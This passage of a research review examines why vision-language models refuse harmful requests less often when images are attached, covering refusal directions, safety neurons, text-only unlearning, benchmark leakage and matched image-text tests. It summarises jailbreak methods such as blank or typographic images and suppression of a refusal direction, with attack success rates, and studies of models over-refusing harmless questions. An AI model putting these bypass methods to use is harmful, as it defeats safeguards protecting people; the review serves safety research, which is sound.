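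The 57% rate is hard to reconcile with the rate of about 5% for illegal activity with random pictures in Xin Liu's pilot. The questions and scoring differed. Xin Liu's team did not count answers that didn't address the question, while Qin Liu's judge counted a safe answer as a refusal, which may have inflated the rate for blank images if the model rambled about them. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

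The effect of a blank image varies by model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uncontrolled Variable* that it raised the attack success rate of the open model Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to zero. So whatever a blank image does to LLaVA's hidden states, it isn't a general result of giving a language model vision.

### Harm in the image and harm in the text

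The two accounts could both be right, because they may describe different cases. In Zou's requests the harm is hidden in the picture, so a model that reads the picture badly has little basis for refusing. In Wei's requests the harm is stated in the text, so the failure has to come later.

The results don't divide quite that neatly. Zou and colleagues also paired blank images with the text-only versions of their unsafe requests, which included the captions, so the text fully conveyed the harm. The hidden states still moved towards the "safe" side. Wei's direction, which comes from openly harmful text, also restored many refusals when the harm was in the image. It was less effective there on LLaVA, where 35% of the HADES attacks still succeeded, compared with 12% when the harm was in the text. This gap would be expected if LLaVA sometimes fails to detect harm in a picture as well as failing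 to refuse. In the other two models, the same correction brought the rate below 10%, so this may be a weakness specific to LLaVA.

A successful correction doesn't show which account is right, because the model would refuse again whether the correction repaired its judgement or its response to that judgement. Wei's direction, d, is also defined by the outcome it is supposed to explain. It points from refused requests to answered ones, so answered requests will tend to score higher on it. It also predicts behaviour on new datasets, which makes it a good indicator of refusal but doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm.

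The classifiers have a related weakness, since they show that the hidden states contain information but not that the model uses it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a classifier trained on harmful and safe content may learn to detect weapons, for example, rather than anything related to refusal. They trained theirs to separate harmful requests that a model had refused from safe ones that it had answered. They then tested individual neurons (single numbers within a layer) by setting each to its average value on safe requests and checking whether the model became less likely to refuse.

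In ten newer models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the team found 48 to 130 neurons per model that supported refusal of harmful text. The same search with harmful images found at most nine per model, and none in two models. When the team paired a neutral question with a harmful image, the models refused about 65% of the time. Silencing the neurons found with text lowered that rate by about 20 percentage points on average, while silencing those found with images had no consistent effect. Refusals of harmful images therefore seem to depend partly on the mechanism for refusing harmful text. This fits Xu and colleagues' conclusion that images reach the refusal layers in a form those layers do not recognise. Most of the images used to find the neurons came from one dataset, and the team did not examine the image encoder or the connecting module. They also stress that visual safety may be spread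 across many neurons, which a search for individual neurons would miss.

Evidence from video tends to support Wei's account, even when the harm is visual. *V-DEAL* (2026) measured how closely the hidden states of six video models aligned with a direction associated with refusal, and found that harmful footage detectably affected this alignment. It concludes that the models fail to connect understanding with refusal.

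For openly harmful text, Wei's account seems more convincing, because the text contains the whole request and the model's hidden states differ from those for harmless requests. When the harm is in the picture, both failures probably occur, in proportions that depend on how well the model reads images. This conclusion rests mainly on models with 7 to 19 billion parameters, most of them several years old. In Wei and colleagues' MM-SafetyBench test, attacks on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded only 6.0% of the time before any correction.

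### When a model sees the answer and still refuses

A gap between what a model registers and what it does can also produce too many refusals. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models harmless questions about pictures, once normally and once with an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question in VQA-v2, a standard collection of questions about everyday photographs, without the instruction but declined 32% with it. LLaVA-1.6 declined 13% with the instruction.

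The team tested whether the models were still using the picture by corrupting it and measuring how much the score of the response's first word changed. Corrupting the picture still changed the score when the models declined to answer. But in those cases the first word usually belongs to the refusal, so the test shows that the picture influenced the decision to decline but doesn't establish that the model had the answer ready.

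They then computed a refusal direction from declined and answered questions, much as Wei's team did, and suppressed it. Qwen3-VL then declined only 9% of the VQA-v2 questions. Its share of correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and its share of wrong answers from 5% to 10%, so it could correctly answer many of the questions it had declined. Intervening in later layers had the largest effect, which suggests that refusal arises late, after the models have processed the picture.

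This shows that a model can use a picture and still have its response determined by a separable refusal signal, as Wei's account requires. But the questions were harmless, so it doesn't test how images weaken refusals of harmful requests. The separation is also less clean on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Suppressing the refusal direction there raised Qwen3-VL's correct answers by 27 percentage points and its wrong answers by 30. The added answers were no better than guessing, so the model may have had good reason to decline those questions.

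## Is the image the cause? Text-only remedies, matched tests and current models

Several experiments have found that training a multimodal model on text alone makes it much more likely to refuse harmful requests that come with a picture. This would be unexpected if refusals learned from text did not carry over to images. The image may therefore matter less than Liu and colleagues supposed, or the usual tests may measure its effect badly.

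### Training on text alone

The backbone writes every answer. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a backbone trained on text to avoid harmful answers should also avoid them when the request includes an image. They tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B using machine unlearning, leaving the image encoder and connecting module unchanged.

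The training data consisted of harmful questions with harmful answers, plus ordinary questions, all without images. Training minimised the sum

L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is small when the model is likely to give the harmful answer, so subtracting it trains the model away from that answer. L_refuse is small when the model is likely to refuse the harmful question. L_keep measures how far the model's responses to ordinary questions have drifted from the original model's.

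For comparison, the team trained other versions on either FigStep's typographic images or JailBreakV, a more varied collection of image attacks. They tested all versions on two sets of harmful requests with images, Jailbreak in Pieces and a part of JailBreakV kept out of training. The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5, Jailbreak in Pieces | LLaVA-1.5, JailBreakV | LLaVA-1.6, Jailbreak in Pieces | LLaVA-1.6, JailBreakV |
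|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | 54.9 | 40.7 |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.5 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 20.0 |
| Training on refusals, FigStep images | 61.1 | 38.2 | 53.3 | 39.2 |
| Training on refusals, varied image attacks | 7.9 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Text-only unlearning gave the lowest rate in every column. It took about 2 hours, compared with about 14 for the versions trained on images. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at 68%.

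This is hard to reconcile with a strict claim that text safety does not carry over to images. But it doesn't show that text is the better training material, because FigStep is small and has only one format, and the model trained on varied image attacks did almost as well as the one trained on text. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the training data matters more than whether the data includes images.

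Unlearning may also work when the model doesn't recognise harm in a picture. It penalises harmful answers directly, so it can take effect after the model has started to write, even if the image didn't trigger a refusal at the start. In one published example, the unlearned model names the drug-related items in the picture and then declines to help. Once the model has put the picture's content into words, what it learned from text can apply.

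### Tests that give the picture away

In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer the simpler explanation that a model can pass many tests of image safety without looking at the image, a flaw they call visual leakage. (Dongrui Liu, the second author, is not part of Xin Liu's team.) Suppose a photograph shows a carton of milk well past its date. A model can give the right warning from the words alone if the user asks "Can I drink this spoiled milk?", but it has to read the carton if the user only asks "Can I drink this?"

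To measure leakage, Hu and colleagues had a safety classifier judge each request twice, once with its image and once without. The requests came from SafeBench (the typographic set), JailBreakV, the multimodal part of HarmBench, and VLSafe. In all four, the share of requests the classifier judged harmful both times was less than 1 percentage point below the share it judged harmful with the image. With GPT-4o as the judge, the difference was at most 5 points, so the text alone was still enough to identify more than nine in ten of the harmful requests.

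Training on text alone worked about as well on these tests as training with VLGuard's images. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 harmful questions with safe responses and 1,000 harmless questions, all without images. Its rate of safe responses rose from 51% to 96% on SafeBench and from 25% to nearly 100% on VLSafe. Zong and colleagues' text-only training had left attack success on FigStep at 87%, although FigStep uses the same collection of harmful instructions as SafeBench. Leakage probably explains the difference, since the SafeBench examples in Hu's paper repeat the instruction in the typed question.

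Hu and colleagues also repeated the textual unlearning and again got very high safety rates, but the resulting model was no longer useful. It kept repeating itself, and so scored zero on two tests of general ability. The failure may be specific to their version, which changed all the backbone's weights, whereas Chakraborty's team had trained only a small set of added weights.

MM-SafetyBench was not among the four tests. Hu and colleagues treat it separately and describe it as less affected, which makes sense because Xin Liu's team had moved the key phrase from the question into the image. But Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, list it among the benchmarks with leakage. Hu's results support the description of it as less affected. On the images that combine a picture with the written phrase, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely 20% of the time before safety training,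 53% after training on text and 91% after training on images. If the questions had revealed all the harmful content, text training should have worked about as well as image training.

### How text training does without leakage

Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, a benchmark of 2,241 image-text pairs meant to be free of leakage. Language models wrote harmful questions to go with images, GPT-4o reworded the questions until they looked harmless by themselves, and people checked the pairs. A response counts as safe if it refuses or warns the user. The percentages of safe responses were as follows.

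| Model | No added safety training | Trained on text | Trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

Training with images did better than text-only training for all three models, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it is better when the text doesn't reveal the danger. But for Qwen2-VL-7B, text-only training produced about five-sixths of the improvement. Evidently, refusals and warnings learned from text can carry over to images in some models, even without leakage. The two kinds of training also used different questions and answers, so images were not the only difference between them.

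In a fairer comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on the same pairs of better and worse answers with and without their images. The model responded safely to 27.0% of VLSBench after training with the images and to 14.0% after training without them. Removing an image can still remove what made a question harmful, which leaves the model with less to learn from.

Leakage also doesn't fully explain Chakraborty's result. Text-only unlearning cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 75.7% to 7.5% in Jailbreak in Pieces, a test where Hu's team did not measure leakage. In at least one of the test's published examples, the typed request doesn't identify the objects, and only the picture shows that they are for using drugs.

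More importantly, leakage can explain why training on text makes a model safer, but not why the model was unsafe with images before that training. In Hu's test with images, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to only a quarter of VLSafe's openly harmful questions before safety training, yet Qin Liu's team had found that it refused nearly all of them as text. A test of whether an image disrupts a refusal should state the harm in words. Leakage is a flaw only in a test meant to show that the model understood the image.

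### Failing to refuse and failing to notice

On VLSBench, a model can fail even if images have no effect on its refusals, because it has to notice that a harmless-looking question becomes dangerous when combined with the picture. Hu and colleagues replaced the image with a caption in 200 of its image-question pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of safe responses rose from 16.0% to 22.5%, but InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. Two text-only language models given the captions had safe-response rates of only 22.0% and 33.5%.

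Most of the failures remained without any image. The captions may have left out some of the danger, but these results suggest that the main difficulty on VLSBench is connecting two pieces of information, even when both are in text. This is probably the best evidence in Hu's paper against blaming the image, although Hu and colleagues read the experiment as showing that captions make models safer.

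Many models can make the connection when something prompts them to look for danger. On a sample of 500 VLSBench pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely 6.6% of the time. Adding the safety reminder that Xin Liu's team wrote for MM-SafetyBench raised this rate to 36.2%, and a reminder by Hu's team raised it to 44.5%. However, all the pairs are harmful, so a model that warned about everything would also score well.

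Lou and colleagues' benchmark, SaLAD, includes harmless cases as a check on this. It pairs 2,013 real photographs with everyday questions, and slightly more than half of the pairs involve a danger that the text doesn't reveal. In one, a user shows the gear for a 60-kilometre bicycle ride, with no helmet, and asks for suggestions. A refusal wouldn't help this user, so a response counts as correct only if it identifies and explains the danger.

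Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the 18 models, responding correctly to 57.2% of the dangerous cases. The average was 30.7% and the lowest score was 10.9%. The models rarely refused harmless questions, answering between 89% and nearly 100% of them. GPT-4o judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human verdicts in about 94% of a sample.

None of this shows that an image weakens refusal, because a question about cycling gear contains nothing to refuse. Lou and colleagues also found that safety prompts and existing safety training, which had worked well on an earlier, smaller test, helped little on SaLAD. Teaching a model to refuse crimes doesn't teach it to spot a missing helmet. Liu's claim concerns a different failure, in which models follow instructions in an image that they would refuse as text.

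### The same request with and without an image

The most direct way to isolate the image's effect is to give a model the same request in two forms, one that shows the dangerous object and one that names it. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 such requests, all written by hand. In one, the user shows a picture of dishwasher tablets and announces a plan to eat "this", while the text version names the tablets. People judged every response and counted it as unsafe only if it encouraged or helped with the dangerous action, a stricter standard than most automated tests use.

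The team tested ten models with images but only two of them with text versions too. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model, responded unsafely to 7.3% of the requests with images and 2.5% of the text versions (about 29 and 10 responses). GPT-4o responded unsafely to 1.0% of each. Röttger and colleagues call a response "safe by accident" if it does no harm but misses the danger, for example because the model misread the picture. Adding the image raised the share of such responses from 2.3% to 9.0% for MiniCPM-2.6 and from 0.5% to 5.5% for GPT-4o.

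Language could matter more than the image. Röttger and colleagues translated all the requests into ten other languages and tested MiniCPM-2.6 and GPT-4o on half of the requests. MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe responses to 3.0% of these in English and 36.5% in Hindi, while GPT-4o gave no unsafe responses in any of the 11 languages.

Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, extended the test to Japanese and to newer models. They put 80 requests to each of five models, once with images and once without. Two native speakers scored every response from 1 to 5, and a third settled disagreements. Scores of 1 and 2 count as safety violations, 3 as safe but useless, and 4 and 5 as useful answers. The results with images, in percent, were as follows.

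| Model | Violations | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.2 | 85.0 |
| LLM-JP-4-VL | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.0 | 47.5 |
| InternVL3 | 23.8 | 28.8 |

Compared with the text versions, violations rose slightly for the two closed models, GPT-5 and Gemini, and barely changed for the three open ones. The open models became less useful, because they often replaced a proper warning with a short or irrelevant reply. Across all five models, the average violation rate was 10.7% both with and without images, while useful answers fell from about 67% to 48%. These are simple averages of the published rates for two kinds of request. With images, the violation rate fell from 10.7% to 7.5% when users asked whether they could do something dangerous, but rose from 10.7% to 13.9% when they announced that they would do it.

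Only Gemini's increase in violations was statistically significant, and its 6.2% violation rate corresponds to just five answers. Even if Gemini had handled every request safely in text form, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the team's threshold of 0.05. The finding therefore depends on a more lenient version of the test. GPT-5's rate is also uncertain because a content filter on Microsoft's Azure service rejected some requests before the model could answer.

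Misreading the image explains part of the problem but not most of the violations. The models clearly misidentified the image in 38 cases, giving safe but useless answers in 25, unsafe answers in 9 and useful answers in 4. The published rates imply about 40 violations in total, so in roughly three-quarters of them the model had not obviously misread the image.

These differences are far smaller than the jump from 2% to 62% that Qin Liu's team measured in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The models are newer, but the experiments also differ. Qin Liu's team kept all the harmful content in the text, while the matched tests move one harmful element into the picture. The matched requests are also simple, and most concern what the user should do rather than how to do something harmful. A model that does well on them could still comply with a more elaborate request.

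### Newer models

Large benchmarks show that some recent models still often give harmful answers to requests with images. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, tested 17 models on 3,801 harmful image-text pairs, and the share of harmful answers ranged from 11.3% for the largest Qwen3-VL to 55.6% for DeepSeek-VL2. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers 11.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 34.4%. There are no text-only rates to compare these with, so they don't show how much of the harm is due to the image.

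The benchmark does vary how openly the text and the image express the harmful purpose. Models generally refused less as the text became more indirect, and this drop was larger when the image didn't state the purpose in writing. Written words in an image therefore seem to help these models refuse, whereas they had helped to get around LLaVA-1.5's refusals. When both the text and the image looked harmless, the share of responses that addressed the request at all fell to about half, which again suggests that the models didn't notice the harmful purpose.

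Shi and colleagues took some of their material from MM-SafetyBench, discarded every pair in which the generated picture failed to convey the harmful purpose, and kept 430 pairs. The discarded pairs support the suspicion that generated pictures had little effect on LLaVA-1.5 in Xin Liu's experiments partly because many of them didn't convey the request.

Few comparisons isolate the image's effect in models from late 2025 onwards, and their results disagree. In Noe's tests, the image made little difference to safety, while the blank image in Zhang and colleagues' experiment made Claude Sonnet 4.6 safer. Results from deliberate attacks are less reassuring. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) compared disguised requests in text and image form on six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They conclude that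 safety training on text does not automatically extend to harmful intent expressed through images.
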